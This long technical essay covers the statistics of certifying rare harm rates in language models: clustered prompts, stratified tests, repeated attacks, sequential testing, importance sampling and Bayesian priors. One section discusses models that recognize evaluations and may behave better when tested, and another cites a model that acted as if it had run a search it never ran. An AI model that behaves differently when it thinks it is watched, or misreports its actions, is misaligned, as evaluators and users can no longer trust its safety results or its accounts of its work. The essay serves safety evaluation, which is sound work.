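Suppose evaluators draw 500 prompts from a source in which 0.2% of prompts produce harm half the time and the rest never do, so the overall harm rate is 0.1%. They sample each prompt 20 times, for 10,000 outputs. If the outputs were independent, the chance of finding no harm would be 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.005%. But the test finds no harm whenever the 500 prompts include none of the bad ones, which happens about 37% of the time (0.998⁵⁰⁰). Sampling a bad prompt 20 times will almost certainly expose it, but repeated sampling doesn't make the test more likely to include one.

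In this example ρ is about 0.5, the design effect is 10.5 and the effective sample size is about 953. Kaur advises against using 953 in the exact binomial test. That test requires a whole number of independent outputs and the probability of each possible count, but the design effect corrects only the variance. Seven harmful outputs in 10,000 would become 0.67 in 953, which isn't a possible count.

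Kaur prefers a beta-binomial model, in which each prompt has its own harm rate. These rates follow a beta distribution (a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1), and the number of harmful outputs from each prompt is binomial. The model uses the actual counts and gives a probability for each one, including high counts from a single bad prompt.

A beta-binomial model describes the data better than a reduced sample size does, but its answer depends on the beta curve having the right shape. With the same harm rate and the same ρ, it puts the chance of a clean test at about 17%, less than half the true figure, because it spreads the harm over more prompts. The reduced sample size gives 39%, which is closer. When harm is rare, no pattern with the same rate and the same ρ makes a clean result noticeably more likely than the reduced sample size implies, so this cruder method is also the more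 cautious one for a clean test.

Both methods need a value for ρ, but evaluators can't estimate it from a clean test because all the verdicts are the same. They have to use an estimate from another model or an earlier test. The next table shows the one-sided 95% upper limits that a clean result would give under different assumptions.

| Treatment of 500 prompts with 20 clean outputs each | Upper limit on the harm rate |
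|---|---|
| 10,000 independent outputs | 0.03% |
| Beta-binomial model, ρ = 0.5 | 0.17% |
| Reduced sample size, ρ = 0.5 | 0.31% |
| 500 prompts, each counted once | 0.60% |

The last row needs no assumption about ρ. The share of prompts that produce any harm in 20 tries is at least as large as the harm rate per output, so an upper limit on that share is also an upper limit on the harm rate. Evaluators who have no good estimate of ρ should use this limit.

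### More prompts or more samples per prompt

For a fixed number of outputs, the estimate is most precise when every output comes from a different prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this for a related measurement, assuming new prompts cost nothing. If the evaluators in the example had used 10,000 different prompts, their chance of missing the harm would have been the 0.005% that independence implies. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes 80% of the variance on the MMLU exam to differences between questions, so its budget goes to new questions before new wordings or repeats.

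Prompts do cost something, especially if experts write them. If a new prompt costs C and each output costs c to generate and judge, the cheapest number of samples per prompt for a given variance is

m = √[(C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ].

If ρ is 0.5, a prompt costs $20 and each output costs 5 cents, m is 20. If the prompt costs 50 cents instead, m is about 3.

Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, argues for taking more samples per prompt. The study ran about 90 prompts, five from each of 18 risk categories, on four models: GPT-4o, GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3N E4B. It first sampled each prompt three times at temperature zero, the setting with the least randomness, and then 100 times at the same setting. It also sampled each prompt 50 times at one higher temperature and 20 times at another.

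With three samples, GPT-OSS scored 0.989 out of 1 for safety and Gemma 0.978. With 100 samples, or 9,000 outputs per model, they looked much less alike:

| What counts as a failure | GPT-OSS | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful output | 1.3% | 5.4% |
| Harmful output, or no explicit refusal | 1.7% | 19.5% |
| Either of these, or gibberish | 7.8% | 19.5% |

Broadwater's main results use the broadest definition of failure, so they aren't harm rates. Most of GPT-OSS's failures were gibberish, and most of Gemma's were answers that didn't clearly refuse.

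More samples of the same prompts make the estimated failure rate more precise but don't raise the rate itself, which weakens the study's conclusion that testing with few samples hides failures. Under Broadwater's scoring rule, the labels from the 100-sample runs correspond to scores of about 0.92 for GPT-OSS and 0.88 for Gemma. Chance alone would very rarely produce gaps this large between the two sets of runs with three samples of 90 prompts, so something else probably differed between them.

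Broadwater also reports that the share of prompts without any failure fell for every model. That share has to fall as samples are added, even if the model's behavior doesn't change. For example, a prompt that fails 1% of the time has a 3% chance of failing at least once in three samples and a 63% chance in 100 samples.

Broadwater treats each output as an independent trial but cautions that correlated outputs would make the uncertainty estimates too optimistic. For claims about new prompts, the number of prompts, 90, matters most. Even if none of the 90 had failed, the upper limit on the failure rate would be 3.3% without any assumption about ρ. The study is better evidence about what happens when these 90 prompts are repeated, which is useful to know if users retry.

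Anthropic's card for Claude 2 reports harm on 4 of 328 prompts. Because each prompt was sampled five times, this gives a rate per prompt but not a rate per response. According to the card, the attack disrupted the model in about half of the responses to one of the four prompts, which Kaur calls a verbal description of intra-cluster correlation. The rate per prompt also depends on how many times Anthropic sampled each prompt. A prompt that produces harm 10% of the time has a 41% chance of being counted with five samples and an 88% chance with 20.

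### Templates and topics

A test with one output per prompt can still have clusters because, as Kaur points out, benchmark writers produce many prompts from a modest number of templates. With 25 prompts per template and a ρ of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. A test with a 1% limit and a true rate of 0.5%, which needs 1,940 independent items, would then need roughly 6,600.

Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect on GSM-Symbolic, a set of school math problems in which each template has many versions with different names and numbers. Qiu ran a small math model on the problems and repeatedly drew sets of 100. The score's standard deviation was 2.7 percentage points when the 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from 10. The correlation within templates was about 0.74, so by the design effect formula the 100 problems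 from 10 templates were worth about 13 independent ones. The 95% confidence intervals that assumed independence contained the score for the whole pool only 51% of the time.

Qiu also tested whether evaluators can correct for this in advance. A pilot on other questions gave an estimate of ρ, and widening the intervals by the square root of the design effect brought their coverage back to between 93% and 98%. Estimating the correlation from the test set itself worked less well, with 85% coverage for 10 templates, because so few templates give little information about how templates differ. The pilot results are encouraging for common failures, but a pilot for a rare harm might not contain a single harmful output, and then it can't give a useful estimate of ρ.

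Very large clusters can greatly increase the number of test items needed, even when the correlation within them is tiny. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared models on MMLU-Pro, an exam with 14 subjects and about 859 questions in each. Treating the subjects as clusters raised the number of questions needed to separate two of the models from 432 to 13,621, which is more than the exam has. This increase implies a ρ of about 0.036.

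This correction is appropriate if the claim concerns exam subjects in general, because the 14 subjects are then a small sample. If the claim concerns only these 14 subjects in these proportions, the choice of subjects adds no sampling error. Qiu demonstrated the difference on MATH-500, a set of competition problems. Ordinary intervals covered the true score 58% of the time when the mix of subjects and difficulty levels changed from draw to draw, and 99% of the time when Qiu fixed the mix. In a safety test, the hazards are usually a fixed list that the evaluators chose. Jailbreak templates, however, are a sample of the many that attackers could use, so evaluators should treat them as clusters.

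### From the test prompts to deployment

An upper limit on the harm rate applies only to the source of prompts that the evaluators sampled. If a model refuses every harmful request in English and complies with every one in Zulu, an English test will show no harmful responses, however large it is. Kaur points out more generally that such a result puts no limit on the harm rate in deployment without some assumption linking the test to deployment.

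One way to make the link is to divide requests into kinds and weight each kind by its share of deployment. If a share w₁ of requests has harm rate p₁, a share w₂ has harm rate p₂, and so on, then

deployment harm rate = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

The test doesn't need to contain the kinds in those proportions. In a stratified test, evaluators sample each kind separately, calculate an upper limit for each, and add up the weighted limits. To keep the overall risk at 5% with three kinds, they can allow each limit a 1.67% chance of being too low. Suppose they get these results:

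| Kind of request | Share of deployment | Items | Harmful outputs | Upper limit | Weighted limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 10,000 | 0 | 0.041% | 0.040% |
| Sensitive topics | 1% | 2,000 | 20 | 1.6% | 0.016% |
| Jailbreaks | 0.1% | 500 | 100 | 24% | 0.024% |

The weighted limits add up to 0.08%, so the evaluators can claim a deployment harm rate below 0.1%. The raw rate in the test, 120 harmful outputs in 12,500, is 0.96%, but it mostly reflects how many jailbreaks the evaluators chose to include. Ordinary requests contribute half of the 0.08%, even though none produced a harmful output in the test, because they make up most of the traffic and the small uncertainty about their harm rate therefore gets a large weight.

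A random sample of 12,500 deployment requests would give about as tight an upper limit on the overall harm rate as the stratified sample. If the observed rates were the true ones, it would produce about four harmful outputs, for a limit of about 0.07%. But it would include only about a dozen jailbreaks, too few for a tight limit on their harm rate. Stratifying is therefore most useful when evaluators also want a limit for a particular kind of request.

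The weights can be wrong too. If jailbreaks made up 1% of requests instead of 0.1%, the same test results would support only a looser limit of about 0.3%. Evaluators who don't know the weights can calculate the limit using the highest plausible share for the worst kinds of requests.

Kaur compared prompts from two public test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 real user queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million conversations. Kaur measured similarity in two ways, by the words each text contains and by a neural network's representation of its meaning. On both measures, the benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries (0.18 against 0.057 for words, and 0.19 against 0.055 for meaning). The two benchmarks cover a narrow and partly overlapping range of prompts, so passing both provides less evidence than passing two unrelated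 tests would.

The benchmarks weren't designed to represent ordinary use, and this shows that they don't. It doesn't show how much they differ from real attacks, and Kaur knows of no large public collection of those. Nor does similarity in wording establish that harm rates are similar, because a test set that closely resembles deployment could leave out the one kind of request that causes harm. A test set with very different wording could still predict the harm rate in deployment.

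Developers can avoid much of the mismatch by testing on real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI takes conversations with an earlier model, removes everything after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. The paper compares predicted with actual rates for 20 kinds of misbehavior over several releases. The correlation was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

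Williams and colleagues' worst prediction for GPT-5.4 was the rate of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They trace most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments rather than changes in what users asked. More conversations would have made the estimate more precise without correcting this error.

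A confidence limit from such a test must also allow for prediction error. If past predictions were too low by up to a factor of five, then to certify a limit of 0.1%, evaluators can test against 0.02%, which takes at least 14,978 items at the 5% level. Allowing for a factor of 21 would take about 63,000 items.

Outside evaluators rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the exercise with about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public set volunteers contributed in 2023 and 2024. The predicted rates were, on average, within a factor of about three of the actual rates. For the six kinds of misbehavior most connected to agents (models that use tools to carry out tasks), the errors were about 37 times larger than for the others. WildChat is therefore a reasonable basis for rough claims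 about chatbots but a poor one for claims about agents.

### Users who try again

A harm rate per output measures the risk from one attempt, but someone who wants harmful output can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds 0.1% of the time and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

The same average can also mean a much smaller risk. If 0.1% of requests always succeed and the rest never do, someone who repeats one request 1,000 times still has only a 0.1% chance of success. The risk from repeated attempts depends on how the success rate varies from request to request, which the average doesn't show. Real attackers may do better than either calculation suggests, because they can reword a request that never works and reuse or share a wording that does.

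Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, estimate this risk without running every attempt. They try each harmful request a modest number of times, fit a beta distribution to the success rates across requests, and use it to predict the success rate after many more attempts. They find that an attack that succeeds less often than another on a single attempt can succeed more often after several, so ranking attacks or models by single attempts can mislead. Predicting risk over many attempts is a good use for repeated samples of one prompt. The predictions apply only to the requests and attack method tested, and they depend on how well the beta distribution fits requests that rarely succeed.

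Evaluators can instead set the limit on a whole campaign of attempts. Suppose they want an attacker with 1,000 independent attempts to succeed less than 1% of the time. The harm rate per attempt then has to be below about 0.001%, and certifying that at the 5% level takes about 298,000 clean outputs. Running 299 clean campaigns of 1,000 attempts each takes about the same number of outputs, but supports the 1% limit even if attempts within a campaign are correlated.

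If the attacker adapts, the only sensible test item is the whole campaign. Kaur gives the example of an expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last answer. The hundred prompts make up one trial, and an independent repeat means starting again with a different operator or random seed. If no campaign succeeded, 299 of them would show with 95% confidence that such an expert succeeds less than 1% of the time, but few developers could pay for that many. Ten would show only that the expert succeeds less than 26% of the time.

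### Models that recognize tests

Even prompts that closely match deployment can give the wrong harm rate if the model recognizes the test and acts differently. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well 12 models can tell tests from real use. The models were given 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked yes-or-no questions about where each came from. The score is the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, so 0.5 is chance. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of the three closed-model developers scored highest in its family.

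Tests can be even easier to spot than this suggests. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own transcripts. It labeled 98.9% to 100% of the transcripts in each group of traditional tests as tests, and 5.4% of those from real conversations. In its reasoning, the model mostly cited obvious cues, such as exam-style questions. It labeled OpenAI's simulated deployments, which start from real conversations, as tests at rates much closer to the rate for real conversations.

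Neither result shows that models behave better when they recognize a test, but if they do, the effect on a safety claim could be large. Suppose a model correctly classifies 98.9% of test items as tests and misclassifies 5.4% of real requests as tests. It produces harm on 2% of the items it classifies as real and on none of those it classifies as tests. Its harm rate would be about 0.02% in the test and 1.9% in deployment. It would have a 94% chance of passing a 299-item test for a 1% limit, and the calculation of false-certification risk would not reveal the problem, because it assumes that the two rates are the same.

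Developers look for this problem by searching the model's reasoning and answers for remarks about being tested. According to *The Evaluation Differential* (2026), Anthropic reports such remarks in about 9% of Claude Opus 4.7's transcripts in one alignment test. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) finds similar rates in safety tests and in deployment, except in a jailbreak test. It acknowledges that a model may recognize a test without saying so. So a low rate of such remarks is only weak reassurance, though a high rate is a reason to distrust a low harm rate. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give an assessment of a model's alignment because the model so often remarked on being tested.

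More realistic prompts help, but perhaps not for the most serious harms. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, notes that many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that people are probably not yet using the models for. A model could therefore treat the task alone as evidence of a test, however realistic the details.

### Changes after testing

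A safety claim covers the configuration the evaluators tested: the model, its standing instructions, filters, tools and sampling setting. Developers change most of these after release. If an output filter blocks 90% of harmful outputs and the harm rate with the filter is 0.05%, switching it off raises the rate to 0.5%, though the model is the same.

Williams and colleagues found that misbehavior rates varied more within a typical deployment than between one model and the next. They caution that changes to the standing instructions and other adjustments during a deployment may explain part of this variation. Those adjustments still matter to someone relying on an old test result, because they may have changed the rate since the test.

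The mix of requests can also become more dangerous while the configuration stays the same, because people find and share new jailbreaks. A test that uses last year's jailbreaks therefore gives little evidence about how the system will respond to this year's.

The developer can rerun the test or show non-inferiority on shared prompts before a planned change goes live, but it has to keep checking real outputs to catch changes in what users do. Suppose a judge checks 500 random outputs a day, and the developer investigates whenever two or more are harmful. At a harm rate of 0.05%, chance alone would trigger an investigation about once every 38 days. If the rate rose to 0.5%, the check would catch the rise on the first day about 71% of the time and by the second day about 92% of the time. Because the outputs are sampled from deployment, this check doesn't rely on test items being representative,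 but it finds harmful outputs only after users have received them.

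## Harms too rare to count directly

Checks on live outputs come too late to prevent a severe harm, so a developer needs evidence before release that the harm is rare enough. If the limit is one in a million, showing this at the 5% level takes at least 2,995,731 test items, and a test of that size passes only if none of them produces the harm. A model whose true rate is half the limit would need about 19.4 million items for an 82% chance of passing.

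At 5 cents per output, three million items would cost about $150,000, which a large developer can afford. Prompts and labels are harder to get. The outputs count as independent only if nearly all the prompts are different, and a judge with a false positive rate of 0.5% would flag about 15,000 harmless outputs for people to review.

### The same problem in aircraft software

Civil aircraft have long had to meet much stricter limits, such as fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that this limit is reasonable, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft failing at that rate would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years.

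Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test for such rates. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight, testers would wait an average of 10 billion hours (1.1 million years) to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

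Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate the falling failure rate. For one program, the chance of failure per input was 98% after the first fix and 0.08% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to be reliable enough, and finding the last of those bugs would take about 340,000 years.

Language models are easier to test than flight software. Butler and Finelli's testing times are long partly because flight software handles many inputs per second and can't run much faster during tests. They calculate that a system that receives one input a day would need only 1.3 years of testing if each test took a tenth of a second. A developer can also run thousands of copies of a model at once.

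### How far a clean result moves the odds

A test that is too small to certify a model can still provide some evidence. Kaur measures this evidence by comparing two possible harm rates, a worrying one (p₁) and an acceptable one (p₂). After n clean items, the odds that the worrying rate is the true one become

new odds = old odds × [(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)]ⁿ.

If p₂ is half of p₁ and both are small, the multiplier is about e^(−np₁/2), so it takes about 1.39/p₁ clean items to halve the odds. Kaur takes 100,000 items as the most that evaluators could feasibly run. Even if all of them are clean, they can't halve the odds when p₁ is below about 1.4 in 100,000. If p₁ is one in a million, 100,000 clean items would lower the probability of the worrying rate from 50% to only 48.8%.

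Kaur calls this an impossibility theorem, but the boundary depends on the chosen budget and on the rates being compared. OpenAI has already run two models on 54,218 tasks each, and a million items would move the boundary to 1.4 in a million. If the alternative is a completely harmless model, 100,000 clean items at Kaur's boundary would cut the odds to a quarter instead of a half.

When harm is rare, one harmful output is much stronger evidence than a clean result. If a 520-item test is used to judge whether the harm rate is 0.01% or 0.005%, a clean result lowers the odds of the higher rate by less than 3%, while a single harmful output nearly doubles them.

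Kaur bases the amount of evidence needed on how bad it would be to wrongly release a model compared with wrongly delaying it. If a wrong release is 100 times as bad and the odds that the model is unacceptable start even, a clean result has to divide those odds by 100. This takes 9,204 test items at a worrying rate of 0.1%, 92,097 at 0.01% and about 9.2 million at one in a million. If the evaluators start with odds of 9 to 1 that the model is acceptable, the number needed at 0.01% falls to about 48,200.

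### Expert attacks and known faults

Random prompts provide little evidence because even a dangerous model handles nearly all of them safely. Experts who adapt their attacks to each answer might provide much more. Suppose a campaign of such attacks succeeds against 90% of dangerous models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the campaign fails against a model, the odds that the model is dangerous fall by a factor of 0.9/0.1 = 9. By Kaur's formula, the same reduction would require about 4,400 random prompts with no harmful answers when comparing harm rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, and about 4.4 million when both rates are a thousand times lower.

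A high success rate against dangerous models isn't enough. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, five failed campaigns would lower the odds by a factor of only 7.6, which is less than a single failed campaign lowered them in the first example. Kaur invented all these percentages as illustrations, so they don't show that real red teams are this good.

To measure a campaign's success rate, evaluators need a reference model known to have the fault. Kaur says developers often build such models but almost never report how often their red teams find the fault. A few trials also leave the success rate very uncertain. If the red team succeeds in 9 out of 10 independent campaigns against reference models, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate is about 61%. At that rate, a failed campaign lowers the odds of a fault by a factor of 2.3 instead of 9.

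The reference model also has to be as hard to catch as a real dangerous model would be. Suppose 20% of dangerous models would recognize the test and hide the fault from every campaign. Three campaigns that found nothing would then lower the odds that a model is dangerous by a factor of about 3.6, compared with 729 if the campaigns were independent. More campaigns would not help, because they would all miss the same models.

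Adaptive attacks can provide more evidence than random prompts, but only about faults like those in the reference models. They also don't give an upper limit on how often ordinary users will encounter harm.

### Stopping a test early

A fixed-size test continues even after the answer has become fairly clear. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test lets evaluators stop sooner. *Statistical Model Checking* (Legay and Delahaye, 2010) describes its use for checking computer systems. After each item, evaluators divide the probability of the results so far at the planned true rate by their probability at the limit. They certify the model if the ratio gets high enough, fail it if it gets low enough, and otherwise test another item.

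Suppose the limit is 0.1%, the planned true rate is 0.05%, and the evaluators want at most a 5% risk of false certification and at least 80% power. The ratio starts at 1. Each clean item multiplies it by 0.9995/0.999, or about 1.0005, and each harmful output halves it. The evaluators certify the model if the ratio reaches 20 and fail it if the ratio falls to 0.2. For a model at the limit, the chance that the ratio ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. (Wald's approximate rule, which Legay and Delahaye give, would certify at 16. In this example, its risk of false certification is about 5.3%.)

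A model with no harmful outputs passes after 5,987 items, and each harmful output adds about 1,386 more. Three harmful outputs in the first 900 items are enough to fail the model.

| True harm rate | Average items before stopping | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5,987 | 100% |
| 0.05% | About 14,700 | 85% |
| 0.1% | About 8,500 | 4.2% |

A fixed test with similar power at 0.05% needs about 21,900 items, so the sequential test saves about a third. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report savings of up to 40% on average when a capability is truly absent. The saving depends on which fixed test is used for comparison. For a completely harmless model, the sequential test's 5,987 items are 73% fewer than 21,900, but a developer who expected no harm could have chosen the fixed test with 2,995 items.

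Evaluators don't know in advance how many items a sequential test will need. If a model passes after 12 harmful outputs, the test uses about 22,600 items, slightly more than the fixed test. Very rare harms also still require very large tests. If every rate in the example were a thousand times lower, the sequential test would need an average of 14.7 million items at the planned rate, compared with 21.9 million for the fixed test.

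In an earlier example, extending a fixed test once raised the false-certification risk to 7.6%. Checking the results after every item raises it further. Suppose evaluators certify a model as soon as the ordinary 95% upper confidence limit on its harm rate falls below 0.1%, and stop at 19,439 items if it hasn't passed. A model whose true harm rate is exactly 0.1% then has 13 opportunities to pass and about a 17% chance of doing so. Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, warn carmakers against extending a failed road test of emergency braking for the same reason.

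### Sampling from a deliberately unsafe model

Importance sampling makes harmful outputs common in the test and then corrects for having done so. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, alter a model's internal activations so that it is more willing to answer harmful requests. They sample outputs from the altered model and weight each harmful one by

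probability under the original model / probability under the altered model.

The average weight, with harmless outputs counted as zero, estimates the original model's harm rate for that prompt.

For example, suppose harmful outputs make up 1 in 10,000 of the original model's outputs and 1 in 10 of the altered model's. In 500 outputs, the altered model produces about 50 harmful ones. If each harmful output has a weight of 0.001, the estimate is 50 × 0.001/500, or 1 in 10,000. Sampling 500 outputs from the original model would find no harmful ones 95% of the time. In this ideal case, an equally precise estimate would require more than 500,000 outputs from the original model. Real weights vary a lot, which makes the method less efficient. Angell and colleagues report needing 10 to 20 times fewer samples than with ordinary sampling.

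Angell and colleagues tested five fairly small open models on 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable next word, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 random answers to each request, at least one was harmful for 74% of the requests. Importance sampling estimates from 1,000 outputs per request mostly agreed with the counts from the 10,000 answers. The comparison left out requests for which the larger sample contained no harmful answers, so it provides little evidence about the method's accuracy at rates far below 1 in 10,000.

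The main danger is that the altered model may rarely produce some kinds of harm that the original does. Suppose half of the original model's harmful outputs are of a kind that the altered model produces only once in 100,000 outputs. A sample of 500 outputs from the altered model would miss that kind 99.5% of the time, and the estimate would then be about half the true rate. Nothing in the sample would reveal the mistake. Evaluators also need access to the model's weights, which most outside testers don't have for closed models.

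Importance sampling reduces the number of outputs needed for each prompt, but not the number of prompts. If one prompt in a million always causes harm, evaluators still need about three million random prompts for a 95% chance of including one. Small changes in wording can also affect the estimated harm rate. When Angell and colleagues had another model rephrase one request 25 times, the estimated rate for the model Phi-4 rose from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000 for the worst version.

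To predict the risk from new prompts, researchers estimated harm rates for a random 30% of 7,725 rephrased requests and used those rates to forecast the worst rate among the rest. The forecasts were accurate, but both parts contained versions of the same requests. Predicting the worst rate for unfamiliar requests would be harder.

### Bounds that can only disprove safety

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to search for harmful outputs to a single prompt. A language model gives a probability for each possible next token, so the possible outputs form a branching tree. The search follows the branches most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful outputs it finds. The total can't exceed the true harm rate for that prompt, because any harmful outputs the search misses would only add to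 it. This lower bound is certain to hold if the judge's labels are right, whereas a 95% confidence limit has a 5% chance of being wrong.

In one experiment, Llama 3.2 3B was prompted for the best ways to rob a bank. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the search showed that the harm rate for this prompt was at least 1.34 in a million at one sampling setting. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harm, so it could give only an upper limit, which was 10%. The true rate could be almost anywhere between these two bounds.

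Nazeri and colleagues' method gives a lower bound on the probability of harm, which can only disprove a claim that harm is rare, though they present the method as a way to certify safety. To prove such a claim by the same kind of search, evaluators would have to find harmless outputs that together account for more than 99.9999% of the probability. That might be possible for a one-word answer, but not for a page of text. Three of the paper's experiments defined harm as the presence of a word from a short list, so a refusal that mentioned one of the words would count as harmful.

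In *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2026) predict how many outputs a model can give to a prompt before one is unsafe. They acknowledge that evaluators may see no unsafe output within any feasible budget.

### Extrapolating from milder outputs

If a judge scores how bad each output is, evaluators can fit a curve to the worst 5% and extend it to outputs worse than any they have seen. Engineers use this approach, called extreme value theory, to estimate the size of floods that happen once in a thousand years. The results depend heavily on the tail index, a number that describes how slowly the curve falls. If the index is zero, the curve falls exponentially. A positive index means extreme outputs are more common than that, and a negative index means severity has a maximum.

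Suppose evaluators want to estimate how often a score is more than 10 units above the threshold that 5% of outputs exceed, and the curve's spread is 1 unit. The estimate is about 2.3 outputs in a million if the tail index is 0, about 49 in a million if it is 0.1, and zero if it is −0.1. With a curve fitted to 100 scores above the threshold, the standard error of the index is about 0.1, so chance alone could easily produce any of these estimates.

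*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) tested whether the tail index reveals differences between models that simpler measures miss. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input appeared to raise the index for toxic language by 0.28, and the fitted curve passed a standard check. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 0.009. By Zhou's formula, detecting a difference of 0.1 between two models with 80% power takes about 31,400 prompts per model, because the estimate uses only the worst 5% of outputs.

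Zhou found two other false alarms. The toxicity scores couldn't exceed 1, and scores bunched near that maximum distorted the curve. On a scale without a maximum, indices that had been between 0.9 and 1.2 fell to about zero. One pair of models also seemed to differ at one of five thresholds, but the estimates varied too much between nearby thresholds to be trusted.

Zhou set most of the rules in advance and, applying them, rejected the claim that the tail index separates the models. The rules allowed a comparison between two models only if they passed equivalence tests for average toxicity, both overall and in the worst tenth. Only one of six pairs qualified, so the study is weak evidence that tail shapes never differ, but better evidence that evaluators shouldn't base a safety claim on a tail index from a few thousand prompts.

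### Splitting one rare event into two

Sometimes harm reaches users only if a model produces a harmful output and a filter misses it. If the model produces one less than once in 1,000 times, and the filter misses fewer than one in 1,000 of those outputs, harm reaches users less than once in a million times. Evaluators could support each limit with 3,688 test items and no failures, allowing a 2.5% risk of error for each. That would take about 7,400 items in total, instead of the three million needed to test the combined rate directly.

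Betschinske and colleagues describe the same method for cars, where a false collision warning might or might not trigger the brakes. The method works only if evaluators measure how often the second safeguard fails when the first has failed. To test the filter, evaluators therefore need 3,688 harmful outputs like those the model would actually produce, and these are hard to find. Outputs from an altered model might be easier for the filter to catch.

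Multiplying the two rates from separate tests gives too low a combined rate if the same inputs tend to defeat both safeguards. Littlewood and Strigini report that when separate teams write programs for the same task, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. An encoded request might get past both a model's training and its filter. If the filter misses 10% of the harmful outputs the model produces, instead of 0.1%, the combined rate is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in a million.

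### What evaluators believed beforehand

In Bayesian statistics, evaluators express what they believe about the harm rate before the test as a probability distribution, called a prior, and update it with the results. Through the prior, their conclusion can use evidence from outside the test. The next table shows how four evaluators would interpret the same 100,000 clean items if the limit were one in a million.

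| Prior | Chance that the rate is within the limit, before | After 100,000 clean items |
|---|---|---|
| Flat: every rate from 0% to 100% equally likely | 0.0001% | 9.5% |
| Informed: equivalent to about 3 million earlier clean items | 95.0% | 95.5% |
| 90% chance of no harm at all, otherwise flat | 90% | Over 99.999% |
| 90% chance of no harm at all, otherwise 2 in a million | 90% | 91.7% |

With the flat prior, it takes 2,995,730 clean items to be 95% sure, one fewer than in the ordinary test. With the informed prior, the evaluator was already 95% sure before the test, so the result hardly matters. Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion about software. If engineers need a program to have an even chance of running for a million hours without failure but can test it for only a thousand, they have to believe it is that reliable before they start testing.

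The last two priors look similar but lead to very different conclusions. The evaluator with the third prior expects that if the model can be harmful at all, the rate is high enough for the test to detect, so a clean result rules out nearly every harmful possibility. The evaluator with the fourth prior worries about a rate so low that a test of 100,000 items would usually miss it, so the same result provides little reassurance. Evaluators who use a prior should therefore show how the conclusion changes under less favorable ones.

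The track record of past models could justify an informed prior. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has met its target n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the chance that it will succeed next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes give 92%. But we would have to know that all ten earlier models met the limit, and checking could take millions of outputs from each. The new model also has to be similar enough to the old ones for their record to apply. New abilities might make it too different, and Littlewood and Strigini note that software engineers have no convincing measure of similarity.

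Such a prior is easier to defend for a small update to a model with a long record of use. If the developer can show that the old model produced no harm in three million relevant outputs, and that the update rarely changes the output, the old record is real evidence about the new model, unlike the developer's general confidence in its training methods.

### Releasing in stages

Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers who achieved extreme reliability wouldn't know it until the product had been in use for a very long time. Betschinske and colleagues reviewed ten ways to reduce road testing and found that none could fully replace it. ISO 21448, a safety standard for cars, requires manufacturers to keep monitoring vehicles after release, for instance to check whether their estimate of the remaining risk was right.

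A developer can use live outputs as test items while limiting how many people use the model. In the next table, the developer starts with a clean test of 2,995 items, which supports a limit of 0.1% on the harm rate. At each stage, it releases the model to more users, has a judge check about 30% of the outputs, and continues only if that sample is clean.

| Stage | Limit supported at the start | Live outputs | Harmful outputs expected at that limit | Outputs checked | Limit supported if all are clean |
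|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 100,000 | 100 | 29,956 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1 million | 100 | 299,572 | 0.001% |
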